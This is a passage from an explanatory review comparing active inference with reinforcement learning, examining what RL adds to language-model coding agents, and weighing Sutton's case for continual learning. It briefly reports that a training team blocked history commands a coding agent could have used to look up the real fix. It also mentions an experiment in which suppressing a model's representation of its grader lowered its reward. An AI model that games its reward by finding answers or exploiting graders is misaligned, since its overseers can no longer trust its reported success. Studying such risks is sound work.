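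*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) identifies a more technical difference. In the paper's version of active inference, the agent gets a bonus for reaching states it doesn't expect to reach often. The bonus is about 0.7 for a state it expects with probability 0.5, and 4.6 for one it expects with probability 0.01. Because these expectations depend on the agent's policy, the bonus changes whenever the policy does, and a fixed table of rewards can't reproduce it. Milosevic and colleagues show that one can still solve the problem as a series of reinforcement learning problems, updating the bonus each time.

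Minimising free energy does not automatically produce curiosity either. Cooper and Velasquez cite earlier work showing that extending variational free energy into the future does not produce exploration. Even with the usual formula, the information term makes no difference in simple models with linear motion and constant noise, because every action is equally informative. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restores the term's effect by letting the noise depend on the state.

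### Tests against reinforcement learning

*AXIOM* (2025) is the best-known recent attempt to compete with reinforcement learning. Its agent, which uses no neural networks, divides each video frame into objects, sorts them into types and describes their motion with a small set of patterns, such as falling or bouncing. It learns which pattern and reward to expect when objects come close to each other. When nothing in its model explains a new event, it adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge similar ones. To choose its actions, it simulates possible action sequences and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy.

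The researchers compared it with BBF, an efficient relative of Q-learning, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple games. The table gives total reward, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
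| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM has the highest average of the three on six games, ties for the highest on two and comes last on Cross and Drive. It has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

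This is impressive, but it's weak evidence for active inference in particular. Removing the information term raised the average score on eight of the ten games, though several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to the term drawing the agent towards states that are informative but bad for its score. Merging components mattered much more on some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. Much of AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come from its built-in assumptions about objects, which *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes as typical of arcade games. AXIOM's developers also designed the test games.

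AXIOM also receives rewards from the games, learns to predict them and changes its behaviour accordingly. It is therefore a reinforcement learning method even in the narrow sense.

The same is true of the agent in Akgül, Baykal and colleagues' *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), which adds ideas from the theory to a method that learns the whole distribution of returns. On 19 tasks with simulated robots, it had the best average rank in all three groups of tasks. In the group where agents learned from images, its average rank among five methods was 2.0, compared with 3.8 for the same method without the active-inference component. But the agent has no explicit expected free energy. Akgül and colleagues also write that earlier work had mostly rediscovered familiar exploration methods, without major practical gains for the best reinforcement learning systems.

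Cooper and Velasquez's comparison isolates the information term better, because their agents all know how the world works and use the same search. In a task with four possible diagnoses and two tests to choose from, the active-inference agent was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the reward-only planner, and earned more reward. In an inspection task with 65,536 possible states, the active-inference agent diagnosed 86.1% of components correctly, compared with 78.2% for the reward-only planner, and earned about the same reward. A planner that gave information five times the weight diagnosed 91.4% correctly and earned more reward, so active inference's weight of 1 isn't always best. In a simpler task with mild penalties, the active-inference agent gathered too much information.

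These tasks are still small. Researchers mostly test active-inference agents in simple worlds with a limited number of discrete states, according to *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026). Earlier tests on games like Pong used grids of 5 by 6 or 8 by 4 squares. *JAXbounce* has continuous positions, noisy observations and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Kaul and colleagues ran more than 10,000 simulations, but they compared active inference only with a hand-written rule that calculates where the ball will land. Deep reinforcement learning was already playing Atari's Pong from screen images in 2013.

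### What the preferences explain

A well-known objection is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that creatures like us don't expect to live in dark rooms, so staying in one would be surprising. This is a fair answer, but it makes the explanation depend on what we assume the creature expects.

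If we have enough freedom to choose those expectations, we can make the theory fit any behaviour. If someone sits in a dark room after all, we can say that they expected to. We can choose rewards to fit any behaviour too, so both theories have to be tested on what they predict in new conditions. Unlike plain reward maximisation, active inference predicts that agents will sometimes give up reward for information they can't use. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found in 2009 that monkeys preferred to learn early how much water they would get, although knowing didn't change the amount. This fits active inference, but it also fits a reinforcement learner with a reward for information.

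Critics also argue that the preferences are just rewards under another name. In *JAXbounce*, the agent prefers observations in which a signal for contact between bat and ball is close to 1, and a designer could use the same signal as a reward. Akgül and colleagues write that the preferred distribution "plays the role of the reward function". *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) replies that an ordinary reward is outside the agent's reasoning, so the agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether the reward is right. That is true of the standard set-up, but a Bayesian reinforcement learner can treat the reward function as unknown and infer it.

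The critics are largely right that the preferences can be written as a reward. But like Shakey, the *JAXbounce* agent never learns from a reward, because it starts with its preference and a model of how the ball and bat move.

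## What reinforcement learning adds to a model that can already act

Most agents built on language models learn from rewards at some stage, usually after they have learned much about how to act from text and demonstrations. Researchers can therefore compare the same model before and after that stage to see what the rewards added.

### Learning from four attempts

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug four times, each time in a fresh copy of the project. The attempts differ because the language model picks its tokens partly at random. A program then runs the project's tests on each result. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, train a coding agent this way, using a version of GRPO. An attempt earns 1 if the agent submits its work and all the tests pass. It earns 0.5 if the agent runs out of time or turns but the code it leaves behind passes, and 0 if the tests fail. The advantage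 of each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the other three:

| Attempt | Reward | Average of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted, tests pass | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Ran out of turns, tests pass | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Submitted, tests fail | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Submitted, tests fail | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Training then makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely, those of the second slightly more likely, and those of the last two less likely.

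*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces GRPO to the paper *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model will do on average. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO avoids the need for this second network by using the average score of a group of attempts instead, but the model must then attempt every task several times.

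The method also limits how far the model can move in one round. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\bigl(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\bigr)$$

where $\hat A$ is the attempt's advantage and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. Song and colleagues raise the upper limit so that unusual choices that work can catch on faster.

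They added the reward of 0.5 after training eventually collapsed in an earlier version. At the start of that training, about 20% of runs hit a limit before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing and rewriting tests. In about a quarter of those runs, the agent had already fixed the bug but earned nothing. They also blocked two commands that display a project's history, because the agent could have used them to look up the real fix.

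If all four attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability, where it most needs new ways of reasoning, therefore give it no signal. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of four attempts includes a success only about 4% of the time.

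### New abilities or better odds

When training raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, the model may be solving problems that used to be beyond it, or it may just be solving the same problems more consistently. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model made $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeeded, the estimate for that problem is

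$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 successes in 64 attempts, this gives 6% for one attempt, 42% for eight and 100% for 64.

The score for one attempt and the score for many can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 10% of the time. After training, it solves half of them 80% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 40%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

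Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but when both versions were given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. In a training run by the team itself, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

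Lucky guesses could produce this result, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. In one set, the original model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used sound reasoning. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised the score however many attempts the model was given.

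Their conclusion may depend on how long the training lasts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve problems it could not solve before.

It also depends on what "could already produce" means. A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. In practice, a problem counts as solvable if the model solves it within some fixed number of attempts. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from one in ten thousand to one in ten, the chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts rises from 0.6% to 99.9%. For anyone using the model this is a new ability, even though in principle only the odds have changed.

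### Questions that need two searches

Yue and colleagues tested models that answered each problem in a single reply, and they suggest that reinforcement learning might achieve more if models could interact with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They used a measure they call pass@(k,T), the share of problems that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts of up to $T$ turns each.

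The number of turns matters because an agent can find some information only by using the result of one search to write the next query. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may have to look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many times it starts again.

Zhai and colleagues started with a model of 7 billion weights and trained two copies on the same 200 questions. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration for each question. The other learned by GRPO, with eight attempts per question and a reward of 1 for the right answer. The table gives the number of problems, out of 100 new ones of each type, that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The agents could use up to five turns, except on the mathematics problems, where they had no search tool:

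| Type of problem | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the chained questions, reinforcement learning expanded the range of questions the agent could solve, while fine-tuning narrowed it. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic result for single replies doesn't apply to agents.

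The evidence for this is thin, because the differences involve only a few questions. After reinforcement learning, five chained questions became solvable and one stopped being solvable. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The mathematics problems show roughly how much results can vary by chance. Neither training set included any mathematics, yet three problems became solvable after reinforcement learning and three others stopped being solvable. In another reinforcement learning run, which added a small bonus for finding new combinations of pages, four chained questions became solvable and three stopped being solvable.

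The difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning is better supported. Nine chained questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the demonstrations used for fine-tuning may partly explain the difference. The researchers constructed them from the dataset's notes on which passages contain the answer, and the model trained on them became repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 before training and 46 after reinforcement learning. Extra attempts don't help much if they are nearly all the same, and more varied demonstrations might have avoided this problem.

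Reinforcement learning also lowered the agent's single-attempt score on chained questions from 36.3% to 33.5%. The agent overtook the original model only when each had about four attempts. Zhai and colleagues describe this as trading some reliability for new abilities. But GRPO rewards individual attempts, so one would expect it to raise the single-attempt score. The drop may just mean that 200 questions taught the agent little that helped with new ones.

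Their explanation of the result is closer to Yue and colleagues' than their conclusion suggests. They think reinforcement learning shifted probability towards strategies the model already had, without adding many new ones. The training made agents more likely to get from two searches to a correct answer. It didn't teach them to chain more searches, since they gained little from having more than two turns both before and after training.

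The original model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions using both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. So the experiment measures what a little more training adds, but it can't show what a model could do without any rewards.

### Worse steps and better runs

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, asked where in a run the improvement comes from. They applied GRPO to a model with 4 billion weights on four kinds of task. On all four, the trained agents stayed ahead of the original as the number of attempts grew, which supports Zhai and colleagues. But the lead depended on how many turns the agents could take. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after reinforcement learning:

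| Task | Quarter of the turns: before | After | All the turns: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes (70 turns) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Writing programs (10 turns) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Calling software functions (24 turns) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Querying a database (10 turns) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, reinforcement learning gave no advantage on any of the tasks.

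Zhu and colleagues then compared the original and trained agents on single steps. They put both agents in the same situation, sampled 16 actions from each and scored them. On the grid, they used dynamic programming to calculate the exact value of each move. For programs, they measured the share of tests the code passed after each step. The trained agent did better in only 42.8% of situations on the grid and 46.8% in programming.

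The result reversed when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison. The trained agent then did better in 65.7% of situations on the grid and 67.3% in programming. When both agents continued from the same mistakes, the trained agent reached the goal 51.3% of the time on the grid, compared with 38.6% for the other agent, and 38.5% of the time in programming, compared with 22.9%.

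An agent can therefore choose slightly worse steps and still finish more tasks. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in half of its runs, recovers from a fifth of those mistakes, and succeeds in every run without one. It completes 60% of its tasks. If training raises the mistake rate to 55% but doubles the recovery rate, the agent completes 67%.

The scores for single steps may slightly underrate the trained agent. The value of a move on the grid assumes perfect play afterwards, but an agent that sometimes slips may do better on a longer route that stays away from the holes. In programming, a step that tries out an idea may leave the code passing fewer tests at first but help later. Even so, the programming scores fell during training while success on whole tasks rose, so the agent seems to rely more on correcting itself than it did before.

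The reward encouraged this, because an agent that got everything right the first time earned no more than one that needed several corrections. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed during training, from a tenth of the maximum to all of it, and told the agent how many were left. In programming, this raised the agent's score with a quarter of the turns from 29.2% to 38.1%, above the original model's 34.0%. The score with all the turns also improved slightly. The weakness therefore came from how they had set up the training, not from reinforcement learning itself.

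It would still matter wherever a mistake can't be undone, as may be the case when an agent deletes the wrong records from a database.

### After the demonstrations

Developers often train an agent on demonstrations first and then apply reinforcement learning. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, measured what each stage contributed to an agent for everyday office work, such as reading email and updating support tickets. They used 892 demonstrations from a stronger model and then 343 tasks with rewards. They ran each test task three times:

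| Stage | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.8% | 14.3% |
| After demonstrations | 52.1% | 21.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 31.7% |

In a simple scaffold, the demonstrations did more to increase the number of tasks the agent could sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning did more to make it consistent. In Codex, OpenAI's more elaborate scaffold, reinforcement learning also raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts from 35.4% to 51.5%. Three attempts are too few to tell whether the agent had been unable to solve the additional tasks before this training or just unlikely to.

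Yu and colleagues also looked at 100 runs from each of the last two stages. After reinforcement learning, the agent used general-purpose shell commands for 13.9% of its tool calls, down from 22.6%, because it more often chose a tool designed for the job. It also checked its work more often, for example by reading back what it had written to a file. It got better at recovering from failed commands, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did, but recovery was still its weakest ability.

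In SWE-Master, most of the improvement came from training on demonstrations. The original model, with 32 billion weights, solved 6.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 57.8% after training on about 60,000 demonstrations from two stronger models, and 61.4% after reinforcement learning. A model with 4 billion weights solved 27.6% after training on demonstrations and 33.4% after reinforcement learning.

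Reinforcement learning changed the larger agent's behaviour more than its score. The agent ran more commands, edited more often and frequently used 120 to 140 of its 150 turns, while the earlier version tended to submit sooner. Much of the newer version's advantage disappeared when Song and colleagues let both versions try each task eight times and had another model pick the best attempt. The scores were 70.2% without reinforcement learning and 70.8% with it, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had mainly made good attempts more frequent.

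Song and colleagues also collected results for other open coding agents. For those with at least 32 billion weights, the scores by training method were:

| Training for the task | Agents | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 9 | 20.6–57.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 2 | 39.4–42.2% |
| Further pretraining, then demonstrations | 2 | 56.1–58.5% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 48.6–61.4% |

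The best score comes from combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but the ranges overlap so much that method alone can't explain the scores. The agents also differ in their starting models, data and scaffolds. The two agents in the second row started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning for other purposes.

### Why rewards usually come last

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual order of training. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned by predicting text, trained it on demonstrations written by people, and then applied reinforcement learning based on people's preferences between answers. DeepSeek trained V3 in the same order, using GRPO for the reinforcement learning.

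The leading companies publish less about their newest models, and Song and colleagues complain that this secrecy makes coding agents hard to reproduce. For example, Anthropic's system card *claude fable 5* lists the model's training material only as public internet data, other datasets and synthetic data. The experiment in which suppressing the model's representation of a grader lowered its reward shows that Anthropic also used reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much that training contributed.

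Models are trained on text before reinforcement learning partly because text provides much more information for the same amount of computation. A recorded run of 10,000 tokens gives the model a correct answer to predict at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward for a run of the same length carries at most one bit of information.

Another reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. If SWE-Master's original model had solved each training task 6.2% of the time, only about 23% of its groups of four attempts would have contained at least one success. After training on demonstrations, the average reward at the start of reinforcement learning was about 0.35. With a 35% chance of success on every task, about 80% of the groups would contain both successes and failures, though the real share would be somewhat lower if some tasks were harder than others.

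Better pretraining helps for the same reason. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compared models pretrained with and without records of agents using tools. Both were then trained on the same demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. The model that had seen the records trained more stably and performed better in the end. A model pretrained on examples of difficult reasoning but not on tool use did much worse than a comparable Qwen model on most agent tasks, and adding the tool records closed much of the gap.

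Training a model on prediction can also give it abilities that people often associate with reinforcement learning. Before a final stage of pretraining on worked solutions and tool use, AliceAI's model solved 33.3% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once in 32 attempts. Afterwards it solved 96.7%. Some of this gain came from learning to write out long solutions. After both versions were trained on the same demonstrations, the later one's advantage on a single attempt was 3.8 percentage points in another mathematics competition and 6.6 in competitive programming. The gap was larger on SWE-bench Verified, where the later version solved 54.2% of the tasks and the earlier one 31.0%.

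Demonstrations usually come before reinforcement learning, but they aren't always necessary. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without any demonstrations. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the main model on some demonstrations before reinforcement learning. AlphaZero had no human examples and began with random play. That works in chess and Go because even random play produces some wins and losses to learn from, whereas a model that output random tokens would practically never fix a bug.

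Reinforcement learning for language-model agents depends on an existing ability to act, since it can reward a correct repair only after the model has produced one. This suggests that the rewards don't create that ability, but they can still be very useful. An agent that solves a task every time is far more useful than one that solves it once in eight attempts, particularly when nobody can check which attempt was right. Reinforcement learning can also be used when there is no stronger teacher to imitate.

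The comparisons in this section probably understate how much reinforcement learning contributes to today's agents. SWE-Master's agent, like SERA, had GLM-4.6 as a teacher, so some of the 51.6 points it gained from demonstrations may come from the teacher's own reinforcement learning. All the experiments with agents also used fairly small models and modest amounts of training, while the leading companies can use much larger models and far more training.

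## Whether a system without reward or continual learning is an agent

Any reinforcement learning used to train today's language models normally ends when a company releases them. Richard Sutton thinks such systems fall well short of intelligence. He argued this in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, and again in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from 2026. Javed is a former student of Sutton's, and the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

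The argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence requires a goal.
2. Predicting text is not a goal about the world.
3. Without reward, nothing makes one action right and another wrong.
4. A system whose weights never change can't learn from what happens to it.
5. The world is too large to learn in advance.

Premises 1 to 3 concern goals and reward and lead to the conclusion that a language model has no goal. Premises 4 and 5 concern continual learning and lead to the conclusion that even a well-trained system will do badly once it stops learning. The two parts of the argument are independent, since a chess program that learned from reward still has a goal after it stops learning, and a weather model that corrects itself every day learns continually without reward.

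### Goals that come from outside

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition Sutton likes. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal because it "doesn't change the world", as the system's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive.

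This is right about how a model learns in pretraining, where the text is already written. But when the model is used in a coding agent, its output includes commands that change files, and the goal is in the request to fix a bug.

Sutton doesn't require goals to originate in the system, so this goal could count as the system's even though it comes from the user. He calls the reward function arbitrary, and says it might be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel. When Patel brought up a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such models are "in some way given that goal" of finding a proof. If a designer can give a system a goal through a reward, it's hard to see why a user can't give it one through a prompt, as long as the goal helps to predict what the system does in new conditions.

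Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute what follows from a step in a proof but has to learn what follows from an action in the physical world. He may be right, but this objection is about learning and no longer about goals.

### What makes an action right

In Sutton's view, nothing defines the right thing for a language model to say, so the model never learns what it should have said. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that brings reward. He concludes that pretraining can't even supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial guess about some truth, and there is no truth about what a language model should say.

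This argument has some force for a chatbot in an open-ended conversation, where often nothing settles which answer was best. But there can be a standard without a reward. A coding agent can run the tests to see whether its repair passes, even if nobody turns the result into a number. The planner that used V-JEPA 2 could compare its predictions with a picture of the goal. In both cases some actions are better than others, and the system can detect the difference while it is acting.

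Reward also has a limited role in Sutton's own design for an agent, which has four parts:

- a policy;
- a value function, which estimates how well things are going;
- a perception component, which works out the current situation;
- a transition model, which predicts the consequences of actions.

Sutton told Patel that the agent learns the transition model from what it did and what happened next, not from reward. The model also has to predict rewards, which are a small but crucial part of it. So even on his account, an agent can be right or wrong about most of the world without receiving any reward.

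Sutton says language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. This seems too strong for models trained on technical logs, where much of the text is a computer's response to a command, so predicting the text means predicting the result of an action. He is more convincing when he says that language models can't be surprised in a way that matters, because nothing adjusts their weights when a prediction is wrong.

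The premise about reward also fits current models less well than purely pretrained ones. Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that developers now train models extensively on outcomes, such as whether a proof is correct or a program works. He regards these as tests against the truth rather than against what a person would say. However, he concedes to Sutton's side that people design these tasks to teach particular skills. The model doesn't choose what to explore the way a child does.

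### Imitation as a starting point

Patel disagrees with Sutton mainly over whether imitation can prepare a system to learn from experience. He thinks it obviously can, because reinforcement learning could not have produced today's mathematical and coding abilities from scratch. His example is Go, which AlphaGo learned partly from human games and AlphaZero learned without them. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman, so the human games had not held AlphaGo back much.

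Sutton's doubts come from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, where he argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power, such as search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. He accepts that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience, but he worries that researchers who start this way become attached to the human knowledge and neglect the learning. That worry is about how researchers behave, and it doesn't show that a system trained in this order must fail. By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed further. Javed told Sequoia Capital that people can do as much pretraining as they like, and that his only big objection is that models don't learn afterwards.

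Patel also argues that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the reward depends on how well the model predicted the real token. This stretches the term "reinforcement learning", because the model learns from tokens it didn't try itself. But his case doesn't need the comparison, because imitation can be good preparation for reinforcement learning without being a form of it.

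Sutton thinks imitation is also a poor account of how animals learn. Someone can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can show the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's muscle movements exactly, he would make a different sound.

This depends on what counts as an action. A child gets no examples of muscle movements but hears plenty of examples of words. A language model's actions are tokens, so recorded text gives it examples of actions. Patel also cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate skills. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but he considers imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error.

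### Learning in the context and in the weights

When Sequoia Capital's interviewers mentioned that chatbots remember things about their users, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." But a model's behaviour can change without its weights changing. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the policy, with weights $\theta$ and history $h$, there are two ways for experience to affect the next action:

$$\text{in the context:}\quad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

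$$\text{in the weights:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta\theta_t$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the new observation and $\Delta\theta_t$ is a change that depends on it.

Suppose a project's tests run only with an unusual option. A coding agent tries the ordinary command, gets an error, finds the option and uses it for the rest of the conversation. It makes the same mistake in each new conversation, so over 200 separate tasks it makes it 200 times. If the scaffold saves a note and adds it to every later prompt, the agent may make the mistake only once. An agent that slightly adjusted its weights after each task would probably make it several times before learning the option. For a fact that fits in a sentence, external memory can therefore work better than changing the weights.

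Other things are harder to write down. Javed describes people who can't walk because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note with the instruction "watch your feet" would not have replaced those years of practice. Javed accepts that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but thinks the weights must also be able to change so that the agent can unlearn something that was true for 20 years and no longer is.

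Patel agrees that this is a gap, but suspects that developers could fill it without a new architecture. For example, they could give a model a tool for fine-tuning itself and use reinforcement learning to teach it when to use the tool. He doesn't claim to know whether this would work. Researchers have told him that the simplest method, training a model on everything it observes, works badly.

Some models already change after release. Javed counts two models from the coding company Cursor as examples of continual learning, because the company updates their weights with data from many users at once. He considers this inefficient, since one person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else.

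The large batches help to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what a network has already learned. Sutton thinks the right algorithm can solve this problem. He wants each weight to have its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change, and the network to keep gaining new units with random weights. But Javed says they couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from the start. Their company hopes to develop the methods over the next couple of years, so they are still untested at the scale of a language model.

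### Reinforcement learners that stop learning

The premise about weights also counts against many reinforcement learners, because a policy trained on millions of rewards and then frozen can't learn from what happens to it any more than a frozen language model can. AlphaZero, which Sutton admires for learning without human knowledge, played with a fixed network after its training ended.

Abel and colleagues made a similar criticism of the whole field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. The second dogma they criticize is that learning means finding a solution to a task, after which the learner can stop. They connect this with the Markov decision process, which always has at least one best policy that never needs to change. They would rather treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving. They note that even Sutton and Barto describe an agent as always trying to increase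 its reward, without having to reach the maximum.

The shrinking step sizes that let Q-learning converge also make it slow to adapt. Suppose the can-collecting robot uses a step size of one divided by the number of tries, and has tried an action 10,000 times when a new battery changes the action's value. The robot needs another 10,000 tries to move its estimate halfway to the new value. With a constant step size of 0.1 it needs only seven tries, but its estimates keep fluctuating if the rewards vary. Abel and colleagues admit that it isn't clear how to evaluate learners when there is no final solution to compare them with.

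It isn't even clear-cut which systems are still learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines continual learning relative to a "basis", a chosen set of possible behaviours. An agent learns continually if it searches through this set for ever and never settles on one member. If the basis consists of simple rules such as "run the tests with the ordinary command", the coding agent switches between members as its conversation grows. If the basis includes complete rules that give a command for every possible conversation, the agent has been following a single member since its training ended. (Real conversations also end, so the agent's search doesn't literally go on for ever.)

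### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton insists on continual learning because of the big world hypothesis. In a talk reported by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, Javed described this as the idea that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy, even in principle. Sutton considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems could not fully model each other because they would be equally complex.

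An agent in such a world must rely on approximations, and it does better if they suit the part of the world it is in. Suppose an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict a quantity that alternates between 0 and 10 every 1,000 steps. The best fixed prediction is 5, with a squared error of 25 at every step. An agent that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new observation has a large error after each change, but its average squared error is only about 0.5.

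The premise is open to dispute because, in this example, an agent that could store two numbers and tell which period it was in would make no errors and have nothing left to learn. Language models work somewhat like this, because they store a great deal and use the context to work out which part applies. This helps only if they have already learned the right answer. In a third period with a value of 37, they would make errors unless they could pick up the new value from the context.

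Sutton's best example is a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what particular colleagues and clients want. No training data could have included those details. He dismisses synthetic training data for the same reason. The program that generates it is tiny compared with the world and has no information about what the people in a room are thinking. His conclusion that agents need to learn on the job is convincing, but agents may be able to learn many such details from their context or notes.

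In Lewandowski and colleagues' mathematical version of the hypothesis, an agent that stops learning is never the best one. This result depends on their chosen objective, interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from its experience. They measure it by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that has stopped can't gain anything by this measure, so the result doesn't show that it would do worse at fixing bugs or collecting cans. In their tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, which supports Sutton's view that current methods are not good at learning continually.

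### Four criteria of agency

Sutton's argument is about intelligence, and agency may require less. A robot that follows an engineer's two-line rule never learns, but it still chooses actions in response to what it observes. Researchers have proposed several stricter criteria for agency.

Chan and colleagues assess agency by the four marks already applied to the simulated recommender: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Long-term planning covers both decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions far ahead. By these marks, a program that writes a literature review when given a topic is more agentic than a search engine, whose user has to choose the queries and read the papers. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which a factory robot may have because it runs for a long time without an operator.

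Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set a stricter standard. They require three things:

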